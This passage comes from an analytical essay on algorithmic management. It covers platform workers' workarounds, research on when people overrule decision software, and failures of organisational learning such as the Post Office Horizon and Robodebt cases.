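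Sellers on eBay depend on ratings in a similar way. For *Working for an Algorithm*, Curchod, Patriotta and colleagues (2019) interviewed 77 business sellers in France and Belgium, each with more than 1,000 evaluations, at least 95% of them positive. The researchers expected such successful people to be content but found them anxious. Buyers could give sellers bad ratings but could not receive them in return, and some used this as blackmail. After one jewellery seller sold an item at auction for €19.90, the buyer asked to have it for €9.90.

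According to Curchod (2020), sellers learned with experience to protect themselves. They refuse to deal with buyers whose conduct or messages resemble those of known manipulators, and they set their own rules and block people who won't follow them. Kellogg Insight describes a study by Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman in which workers on a ride-hailing platform and a freelancing platform also learned to avoid bad customers. This helps the workers, but an honest buyer whom a seller blocks for the tone of a message is in much the same position as the customer with the leaking ceiling.

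The sellers had regained some control over their dealings with buyers, but hardly any over eBay's rules. They told Curchod and colleagues that the company never asked for their views before making changes, and a seller of car parts complained that it ignored the ideas sellers sent in. Patriotta is right that one cannot negotiate with an algorithm, but eBay's managers could have negotiated, and the sellers complained that they would not. Curchod and colleagues may overstate how well workarounds protect people, because they sampled high-volume sellers and so left out anyone whom bad ratings had already driven off the site.

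### When the rule keeps moving

Workers can work around a rule only if it stays the same long enough for them to learn it. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied a freelancing platform where workers no longer had such a rule. He drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and his observations as a registered user. The platform had used a five-star rating, which people gamed so easily that nearly everyone had close to five stars. Clients could not tell good freelancers from mediocre ones, so the platform introduced a new score and kept its criteria secret.

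In Marxist Sociology's *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman reports that some freelancers saw their score fall at the end of a project in which they had noticed nothing wrong. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared it to being graded in a class without knowing the criteria. Freelancers who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because either the algorithm had changed or colleagues reported different experiences. The platform offered no appeal. Rahman calls this an invisible cage, a form of control in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to them.

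Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, while others did less on the platform. Their response depended largely on whether they needed the platform for their income and whether their score had dropped. Those who relied on the platform and whose score had dropped tried to persuade clients to work with them off the platform, at the risk of suspension. Those who were less dependent looked for other sources of work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

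All of these people were exercising agency, and some cost the platform money by making deals elsewhere. But they had less freedom to act than before, partly because freelancers and clients had inflated the old ratings and so, without meaning to, helped bring about the secret score. The platform's problem was real too, because a rating that everyone can game is of no use to clients. Publishing the new criteria would have invited people to game those as well, but the platform could have offered an appeal without publishing them.

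### Whether workers shape the system

In *The duality of algorithmic management*, Meijerink and Bondarouk (2021) object that researchers have focused too much on what workers lose. They build on Orlikowski's early work, and through it on Giddens, to argue that algorithmic management restrains and enables workers' autonomy at the same time. The paper is conceptual and takes its evidence from other researchers' studies.

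Some of the benefits are deliberate, such as when Uber's software gives drivers a trip towards home at the end of a shift, which it can do. Workers also find benefits that nobody designed. At busy times, Uber Eats guaranteed couriers about €15 an hour if they made at least one delivery in the hour and declined no orders. Some couriers worked for a rival for the first fifty minutes of each hour, then switched to Uber Eats for the last ten and collected both incomes. Freelancers copied their platform ratings onto social media to attract clients from outside. But one worker's freedom can disadvantage another. Freelancers with high scores win many projects and pass some of the work on to others at a lower rate than the client pays.

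Meijerink and Bondarouk also argue that workers change the system by responding to it, sometimes because people redesign it in response. When meal couriers kept refusing orders from restaurants with a bad reputation, platforms raised the fees for those orders. When freelancers on Upwork took clients off the platform, the company built software to search messages for signs that they were doing so and closed the accounts of those who did.

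Software that learns from data can also change without a redesign. Some freelancers ask a client to divide one project into several small jobs, because a long list of completed jobs looks good. If later clients tend to hire people with long lists, the matching software may start to give the number of jobs more weight. Meijerink and Bondarouk offer this only as a possibility. It is troubling because a freelancer who did one long project well would fall behind without anyone at the company deciding that she should.

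These examples show that algorithmic management does not only take autonomy away. They are much weaker evidence that workers have a say in it, because workers count as "shaping" the system both when delivery fees rise and when accounts are closed. In each case, workers' behaviour prompted the change, but the company chose it. The couriers got the higher fees they wanted because raising fees suited the platform, which could presumably lower them again once enough people accepted the orders.

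### How a workaround becomes the next rule

Most of this research relies on what workers say. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed the people who run the systems. Between July 2023 and April 2024, they held 37 interviews with 17 current or former managers from a total of ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers included engineers, data scientists, and operations and public affairs staff. A first interview was mainly to build trust, and a second covered workers' tactics and the company's response.

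Dasgupta and colleagues divide the companies' reactions into noticing, framing and acting. Their interviews make it possible to follow one tactic through all three:

1. A platform raises the fee for an order when couriers seem scarce. Couriers work this out, and some refuse orders or log off together until the fee goes up.
2. Every refusal leaves a record. A single courier's refusals disappear among thousands of transactions, but when couriers across a whole market use the same tactic, it shows up in the platform's performance figures. Managers said that they often spotted such things by luck, and one said that it took a week or two.
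3. The managers look for an explanation. They check whether the system is badly set up, compare different kinds of data and decide whether they are dealing with gaming, fraud or a protest.
4. They decide whether to do anything. Managers recalled that companies bent on growth used to let even known fraud pass.
5. Engineers alter the system. One platform capped the fee at £45 and set a limit of fifteen minutes, after which it tells the customer that no courier is available.
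6. The cap applies to everyone, including couriers who never refused an order to push up the price. Couriers look for another gap, and their attempts leave new records.

Platforms countered other tactics too. After some couriers faked their location, platforms tightened location checks for all couriers. To stop account sharing, one platform periodically checked couriers with facial recognition. It also introduced a two-digit code to confirm each handover, because some couriers were marking food as delivered without delivering it. A manager said this had happened with about 2% of orders and that the code had cut the rate to a tenth of that. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers unwittingly work for the platforms for free by testing and debugging the systems that control them.

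A trick for gaming the algorithm is safest when few people know it. A courier who tells her colleagues helps them for a while but makes the platform more likely to notice. Gaming therefore gives workers a reason to keep what they know to themselves, even though reflexive control depends on sharing it.

It is less certain whether resistance strengthens the system overall. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the cycle "may" reduce workers' agency over time, and interviews from a single period cannot measure a trend. Several managers said that couriers kept finding new loopholes as soon as the company closed old ones. Managers also know only about the tricks they have caught. Ten of the seventeen interviewees were current or former staff of the same platform, so its practices probably influence the results. Some of the loss of freedom is also justified. A handover code takes every courier a little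 time, but customers have a fair claim to the food they paid for.

The argument is more convincing about what companies learn from a workaround. Suppose the claims handlers discover that marking a claim "awaiting documents" stops the clock, and they use the extra time to read old files. The vendor's next report shows hundreds of claims waiting for documents that nobody has requested, so the vendor changes the software to stop the clock only after a letter has gone out. The vendor and the insurer now know how the handlers gained time, but not why they wanted it, and a handler who is waiting for a plumber to call back can no longer stop the clock.

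The insurer could have read the same figures as a sign that nine minutes was too short. The platform managers first asked whether the system was at fault, but in the example Dasgupta and colleagues quote, the fault was that people could misuse it. Nobody can discover that a target is wrong without asking the workers what they were trying to do.

### Strikes and other candidates for power over the rules

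The managers thought about strikes differently. One said no automated system could fix a strike, because people had decided together to stop work and the company had to understand why. This manager also said the company was open to talks with unions that wanted to work with it constructively. Another described a special team that meets protesting couriers and looks for common ground.

Companies seem to fear bad publicity from a strike more than lost income. One manager put the cost of a strike before Valentine's Day at "13k" and called it "peanuts". Companies have also learned to limit the effect of strikes. When couriers become scarce, software can remove restaurants from the app, so customers see a shorter list instead of waiting for a late meal. One platform released no new code during a strike because newspapers might have credited the strikers if the app had crashed.

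Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that collective action may be better at winning talks and concessions than individual tricks, which tend to lead to new constraints on everyone. That is plausible, but none of the managers they quote mentions a rule that a strike removed or a metric that couriers renegotiated. Talks are a step towards power over the rules, but a company can hold them for years without changing anything.

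Two other cases are weak evidence that workers can change the rules. One of the Finnish delivery platforms stopped ranking its couriers to decide who could book shifts first, but Alasoini and colleagues do not say why, and they found little collective action among the couriers they interviewed. The change was not clearly an improvement either, since everyone could now log in at any time and couriers complained of long waits for work. In the other case, according to Meijerink and Bondarouk, a group of Uber drivers announced a lawsuit to obtain the data that the company's algorithms used about them. The drivers hoped to reconstruct how the algorithms worked and challenge them in later cases. Winning would have let them examine the rules, which they would need to do before they could change them.

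### From platforms to ordinary jobs

The best evidence that workers have power over the rules comes from ordinary employment. *Algorithmic Management* reports that strong unions influenced how employers used algorithmic systems at an American call centre, in Belgian warehouses and in Canadian aluminium manufacturing. It also reports that German works councils could do the same unless union support was weak. In the Canadian case, the union's success also depended on the existing technology and on whether the firm sold into a stable market where quality mattered more than price.

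The same review summarises a study of wearable devices by Martin Krzywdzinski and colleagues that comes closest to a controlled comparison. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices brought standardised tasks, fewer decisions for workers and staff cuts. Where workers had strong bargaining power, similar standardisation made the work less intense. The findings show that bargaining power affects results but not exactly how, because they cover only the short term and the review does not identify which rules workers got changed.

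Findings from platforms therefore apply only partly to employees, who have fewer ways to avoid the system's control than a courier or an eBay seller. The claims handler cannot work for a rival insurer for fifty minutes of each hour, block a customer or log off when the queue looks bad. But Dasgupta and colleagues note that conventional employers have developed grievance procedures, disciplinary rules that employees can challenge, and collective bargaining. Most systems in use also still depend on human managers to step in when the software prompts them, according to *Algorithmic Management*. Employees are therefore more likely than platform workers to have a person they can dispute a decision with.

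A workaround can then alert the organisation to a problem. Dasgupta and colleagues recall a case from Orlikowski's research at a large consulting firm, which had introduced software tools to standardise its consultants' work. The consultants worked around some features they found unduly restrictive, which drew attention to the problems, and the firm modified the tools. Orlikowski called the victory partial because the modified tools also became fixed, and consultants who joined later had to work within them.

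The claims handlers are in a worse position than those consultants, whose colleagues had built the tools. The vendor's engineers would be the ones to notice the handlers' workaround, but they have never met the handlers, and their client is the insurer. They also can't tell whether a handler has paused to read old files or to take a tea break.

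## Whether people who can overrule a system do so

A claims handler who disagrees with the software does not always need a workaround, because some insurers provide an override button. Premise 3 is that people in her position mostly cannot intervene effectively, or do not. Researchers can find out whether handlers use the button largely by counting overrides. It is much harder to establish whether overriding helps, because that depends on what would have happened if the handlers had left the system alone.

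### Too much trust and too little

Critics of human oversight usually worry about automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on who is responsible when software supports decisions, takes its definition from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. A person shows automation bias when a system gives her wrong advice and she neither questions it nor looks for more information. The handler would show it if she sent the leaking ceiling case for investigation without opening the old files.

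Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault. Preti, in *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, traces the term to Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who in 2015 described people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even though it does better than they do. A handler who has seen the fraud score make one bad mistake might ignore it for a month, even when it flags a forged invoice.

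Automation bias is accepting a system's bad advice and algorithm aversion is rejecting its good advice, so nobody can diagnose either from how often people agree with the system.

Discounting a system's output and accepting it without much thought can easily occur in the same office, and even in the same person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. The participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns how people weigh a prediction against their own view and the second concerns whether they make the effort to form one. For example, a handler could accept every score below 30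 without checking it and dispute every score above 80.

Some apparent aversion may come from a lack of feedback. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of a person who supervises a machine, for example one that advises on biopsies. If the doctor orders the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. If she decides against it, she may never find out, so her opinion of the machine stays the same. A handler who pays a claim that the software flagged for investigation will seldom learn whether an investigation would have exposed a fraud. She could override good proposals for years without disliking machines.

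### How often people overrule

One of the largest records of people accepting and rejecting a system's advice comes from dialysis clinics. Preti and three colleagues studied software that recommends doses of a drug for anaemia, which is common in patients whose kidneys have failed. The software simulates how a patient's haemoglobin would respond to different doses and recommends the dose that scores best. A recommendation appears in the patient's record after each monthly blood test, and the doctor may accept it, reject it or leave it until the next recommendation arrives.

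The developer's database held about 1.59 million outputs from 2013 to March 2024. Preti analysed 584,379 of them and excluded the rest, mainly because many were recorded under doctors' identifiers used so often that several people had probably shared each one. Doctors accepted 55.3% of the recommendations analysed, rejected 41.4% and ignored 3.2%.

Doctors were much more likely to accept the software's recommendations when they had another reason for the same decision, so it influenced them least when it recommended something new. Clinical guidelines advise against the drug when haemoglobin is above 12 grams per decilitre. Doctors accepted more than 90% of recommendations for patients clearly above that level, but fewer than half for patients below it, where they have more discretion. They were also about 30 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation that kept the previous dose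 than one that changed it.

Differences between clinics accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance, and differences between doctors for only 9%. This suggests that overriding is partly a local custom that new doctors pick up from colleagues and protocols. Preti did not measure whether the rejected doses would have been better for patients, so the figures do not show whether this custom is good.

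In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed people there. They found that craft workers deliberately overruled forecasts. Some used what they could see, smell or find out locally, which the system did not take into account. Others acted on motives that matter in baking but make little sense for economic efficiency.

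People may override a system because they think its output is wrong or because they reject its aim. A baker who knows that roadworks will close the street on Saturday has grounds for thinking the sales forecast is wrong. Another baker may think the forecast is accurate but still bake more, because she hates to send the last customer away without bread and rejects the aim of minimising waste. Anyone who later compares her order with the day's sales will count her override as an error.

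Managers at an American car-parts retailer overruled their software even more often than the doctors did. Jen Choi and three colleagues describe the retailer's model in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. It recommends which of nearly half a million parts to stock in shops that can each hold about 25,000. Managers overrode about 48% of its recommendations in the product category studied.

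Doctors, bakers and stock managers therefore do use their authority to overrule systems, which refutes the idea that people hardly ever do so. But they have more standing than the claims handler, and nothing in these studies resembles her nine-minute target, so the evidence cannot show how often people would overrule a system under such pressure.

### What eighty overrides can do

Suppose the claims software makes 1,000 proposals to pay or investigate a claim, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer overrides 80 proposals, correcting 50 errors and introducing 30 new ones. That leaves 100 − 50 + 30 = 80 errors, so she has improved on the software, but by only 20 errors.

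Suppose instead that she had picked her 80 claims at random. One proposal in ten is wrong, so on average she would correct 8 errors and spoil 72 correct decisions. That would leave 100 − 8 + 72 = 164 errors, compared with 100 if she had overruled nothing.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
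| Chooses fairly well | 80 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Draws lots | 80 | 8 | 72 | 164 |
| Never picks wrongly | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The last three reviewers have the same override rate, 8%, but leave between 20 and 164 errors. The number of errors left is *E* − *n*(2*p* − 1), where *E* is the number of errors the software makes, *n* is the number of overrides and *p* is the share of overrides that are justified. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if more than half of them are justified.

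This threshold is harder to reach when the software is more accurate. To improve the results, a reviewer has to pick out errors more than five times as well as chance if one proposal in ten is wrong, and more than fifty times as well if one in a hundred is wrong.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an insurer might not. If refusing an honest customer's claim is three times as bad as paying a doubtful one, a reviewer whose overrides correctly pay 20 honest customers and wrongly pay 60 doubtful claims breaks even, although only a quarter of her overrides are justified. Somebody has to decide how the two errors compare before anyone can judge whether the reviewer is doing well.

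The car-parts managers fell well short of the ordinary threshold. According to FM magazine, they made the right decision 53% of the time. In about 10% of decisions they failed to intervene when they could have improved on the model, and in 38% they overrode it when they probably should not have. So about four in five of their overrides were unwarranted. If the model was right every time they made an unwarranted override, it would have been right about 80% of the time without them. Choi and colleagues nevertheless defend human judgement, because the managers did better with particular kinds of product.

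### Managers who knew better

Other research finds that overrides often make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. People hired after the firms introduced the questionnaire stayed substantially longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days.

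Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower rating over one with a higher rating. After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers whose applicants had similar scores. Some of the firms recorded output per hour, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign in those records that managers were giving up length of service to get better workers.

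Hoffman and colleagues' data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as though she had passed over them. A manager whose green applicants were unusually weak might also have been right to pass over them. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both problems, but they compared managers who chose how many exceptions to make, not managers who were assigned to make more or fewer.

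An experiment at a car parts retailer avoids some of these difficulties. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products, for which the tool presumably had years of sales data.

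Judges differ in how well they overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events.

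An average override rate for that court would not show which judges' discretion is worth keeping. It would also be a poor guide to training, since what is useful to learn from the best judges is how they decide when to override the system.

People sometimes override a system for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers assessed an imaginary employee. An algorithm recommended either a high or a low rating. About 60% of managers used the recommendation when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low. Their reluctance to use low ratings was linked to fear of damaging the relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

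Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more likely to use a low rating. When they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, 63% used the low rating. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. The experiment measured whether managers used the ratings, not whether the ratings were right, so it cannot show that these managers judged the employee better. Adjustable weights could also let a manager persuade herself that a rating she finds comfortable is correct.

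### What the person has to know

Overrides are more likely to help when people know something that the system does not. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault caused a tool to show staff mistaken risk scores. Decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall after it was introduced. But staff were less likely to follow it when the score shown was wrong, so any automation bias they had did not stop them from noticing problems.

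*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers decide on applications after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how a shop is run, and less when their own interests diverged from the company's.

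The car-parts managers illustrate both conditions. Their overrides helped with new products, which had little sales history, and with products whose demand was volatile. But they also faced pressure from independent shop owners, who worried about cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model for these shops, they reduced stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's own shops, and often removed parts that would probably have sold.

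Studies disagree about whether uncertainty makes human intervention more valuable. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment with forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved long-term forecasts under low uncertainty the most, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. For the car-parts managers, by contrast, more uncertainty made intervention more valuable.

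One possible explanation is that people have an advantage in uncertain situations only if they have information that reduces the uncertainty. A manager who hears that a rival shop is about to close can improve a shaky forecast, but knowing only that sales are erratic leaves the manager guessing, probably less accurately than the model. In the claims team, the files on the three leaks would count as information that reduces uncertainty, while a vague feeling that the customer sounded honest probably would not.

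### Bonuses, blame and appearances

People may also hold back from a good override because it would lower their pay. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested how managers reward such decisions in a laboratory experiment, announced in January 2025 and described in a press release distributed by ResponseSource. A model makes a recommendation, a decision-maker follows or overrides it, and a manager then sets the decision-maker's bonus. The experimenters varied how many of the recommendations the managers could see.

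In the experiment, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when they had worked harder and reached a better decision. Workers who expect this will be tempted to follow bad advice, so a manager's bonus policy can produce what looks like automation bias. The release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how much it matters in a real office.

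A newer experiment, by contrast, found pressure not to follow a system. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less and did the job worse.

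The two results are consistent if people adjust to what they think their superiors want. When managers regard the software as the standard, departing from it looks reckless. When managers are deciding whether to keep a worker, one who always agrees with the software may look replaceable. The claims handler could face both pressures in the same week, because her bonus depends on speed and her annual appraisal on "initiative".

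Blame probably also affects whether people overrule a system. *Computer Says No* cites a laboratory study by Feier and colleagues which suggests that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. A handler who lets a fraudster get away can blame the score if she followed it, but not if she overrode it.

A recommendation can influence people beyond the information it contains. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation from an algorithm. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40%. This effect was independent of the algorithm's prediction, so more judges would presumably have made up their own minds if they had seen the same score without a recommendation.

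An organisation can therefore change how often its staff override a system without changing anybody's judgement, for example by altering the wording on the screen or protecting staff who disagree.

### People and AI together

Because people can add mistakes as well as knowledge, a person and a system together may not do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

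The experiments in that review used systems that are now old, but later work has not overturned its warning about decisions and has mostly helped to explain it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the same period in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

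The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose the handler is suspicious because a customer has claimed twice before, and then sees a high fraud score. She may feel that the score confirms her suspicion, even though the software raised it because of the same two claims. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their model, how much AI advice helps depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

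People who can overrule a system sometimes make better decisions than it does. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of a tool that assesses the risk of releasing people before trial. Its recommendations did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. But the tool alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not they had its recommendations, and it recommended cash bail unnecessarily for non-white arrestees more often than for white ones. Judges in that court would probably have made worse decisions if they had followed the tool more closely. Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges should not have overruled an algorithm therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the judges.

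The clearest recent success is in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant.

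The trial differed from the earlier radiology experiment in design as well as result. The Swedish software offered radiologists a second opinion and also determined where a second radiologist's time would do the most good, which left fewer opportunities to misjudge its opinion. The trial compared two ways of organising the whole screening process, so it cannot show how often radiologists overruled the software or whether they were right to. An insurer could apply the same principle by giving the riskiest refusals to two handlers, without relying much on an override button.

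Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on systems that fail rarely and unpredictably. The more reliable the system is, the more an organisation may have to spend to keep people watching for failures, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 files needs a good reason to read the next one carefully.

In a well-known experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argued that high-quality AI tempts people to follow it without deliberating, so a firm might do better with a weaker system that keeps its staff attentive. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the advantage of recruiters with the worse AI only just reached statistical significance, on a measure that used their confidence. Collins also suspects that the good AI would have outperformed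 both groups by itself. Given these doubts, it would be unwise for a firm to choose a weaker system on the basis of this experiment.

### Correcting a case and controlling a system

Premise 3 is wrong as a general statement about what people do, because people with real authority often overrule systems. Its other claim, that people mostly cannot intervene effectively, has more support. In hiring, in stocking car parts and in one set of bail decisions, most people's overrides seem to have made results worse by the measures the researchers used. But hotline staff caught faulty scores, a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm, and merchants did well with products whose sales were growing.

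This support is awkward for the critics. If people intervene badly, an employer can reply that it should remove the override button. That would often improve accuracy in routine cases, and an organisation that cares about its customers should not keep a harmful override just to make its staff feel involved. But removing the button would also prevent the handler from using what she has found in the old files. The evidence is more useful for deciding in which cases people should be able to overrule the system than whether they should be able to at all.

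Accuracy is also only one of two aims. The override calculation assumes that everyone agrees which decisions are errors. Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, which is what the firms cared about, but a worker who leaves after two months for a better job might not consider the hire a mistake. The baker who wants bread on the shelf at closing time disputes the standard itself. An override is sometimes her only way to register that dispute, and it is recorded as a bad forecast.

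Reflexive control requires that people can get such disagreements examined and, if they are right, change the system. In the dialysis clinics, doctors often overruled the software without it changing. They rejected its advice 242,156 times in the recommendations that Preti analysed. Each rejection gave the doctor control over one patient's dose that month, but the software, a certified medical device, received no relevant update during the whole period. There may have been good reasons for that, since a medical device shouldn't change with every doctor's preference and the rejected advice may have been sound.

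In the claims team, a falling override rate could mean that the vendor has improved the score, that the handlers have given up, or that they no longer have the skill to spot a mistake. It could also mean that the handlers have gained some control over the system. If they persuade the insurer to stop counting its own contractor's botched repairs against customers, they will no longer need to override those claims one by one, and their override rate will fall.

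## How an organisation loses the ability to question its systems

The fraud score can change only if what a handler finds in the old files reaches someone at the insurer who treats it as a reason to doubt the score. Premise 4 is that an organisation comes to depend on its system until this no longer happens. This can occur even if individual handlers don't defer to the system, since twelve attentive handlers could overrule bad proposals every day while the insurer learned nothing from their corrections.

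### Correcting errors and correcting assumptions

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), the management scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described learning as finding and correcting errors, meaning mismatches between what people intended and what happened. In single-loop learning, people correct the error but keep the goals and assumptions behind what they did. In double-loop learning, they revise those too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room falls below 68 degrees. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

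If the insurer investigates every claim that scores above 80 and honest customers complain about the delay, it could raise the threshold to 90. The claim for the leaking ceiling, which scored 84, would then go through, but a customer with a fourth leak from the same joint might score 93. The insurer would have learned something but would still assume that repeated claims are a sign of dishonesty. Double-loop learning would begin if it asked whether leaks that its own contractor caused should count against customers, or whether nine minutes is enough time to find out what happened.

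This makes reflexive control easier to test for. An organisation has reflexive control over a system if it can change the system's assumptions and goals, as well as its settings and individual results, in response to evidence from the work. It need not change the assumptions and goals often, because most errors require only single-loop learning.

Argyris and Schön thought organisations are usually bad at double-loop learning because people protect themselves and each other from embarrassment. Employees keep quiet about a problem that would expose a superior's mistake, and nobody mentions that they are keeping quiet. Technology plays no part in this explanation, so critics who blame a system for an organisation's failure to learn have to show what the system added.

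### The Post Office and Horizon

Postmasters run most British post offices under contract, and the Post Office, a state-owned company, has used those contracts to hold them liable for missing money. In about September 1999 it began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £12,000 and the postmaster counted £9,000, the Post Office treated the £3,000 difference as a real loss, demanded the money and in some cases prosecuted the postmaster for theft or false accounting.

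Some of these losses existed only in Horizon. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that bugs could produce false losses and gains. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

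A postmaster could recount her cash and swear that she had taken nothing, but she could not show where Horizon's figure had come from. Fujitsu held the technical records that might have explained it. The law also favoured the Post Office. In 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Courts in England and Wales then presumed that it was, unless there was evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held much of that evidence. According to The Japan Times (2024), Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told the inquiry that all parties had known about bugs from the start but that Fujitsu staff had not mentioned them in their witness statements.

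Correction took two decades. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 people took the Post Office to the High Court. In 2019 the judge accepted their main contentions. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "was not remotely robust", according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The first convictions were quashed in 2020, according to a journalist's timeline in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

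Fujitsu supplied new versions of Horizon in 2010 and 2017. But the 2010 version also produced false losses, and the Post Office went on assuming that a shortfall on the screen meant money was missing from the branch. Replacing the software was single-loop learning at best, because it left this assumption unchanged.

The inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that never occurred. It blamed both individuals and two institutions, the Post Office and Fujitsu. Five further volumes will set out the detailed evidence about who knew what. In July, the inquiry's chair wrote that he was still some months from completing them (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *New action on redress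 for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.

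Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in a café over thirteen fortnights, lost the job, and spent the other thirteen fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no wages. The software would average her earnings over all 26 fortnights and show $1,000 of unreported wages for each fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 in all. The department would ask her to disprove this and, if she did not, would demand repayment of any benefits she would not have received on those wages. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from a café she had left years before.

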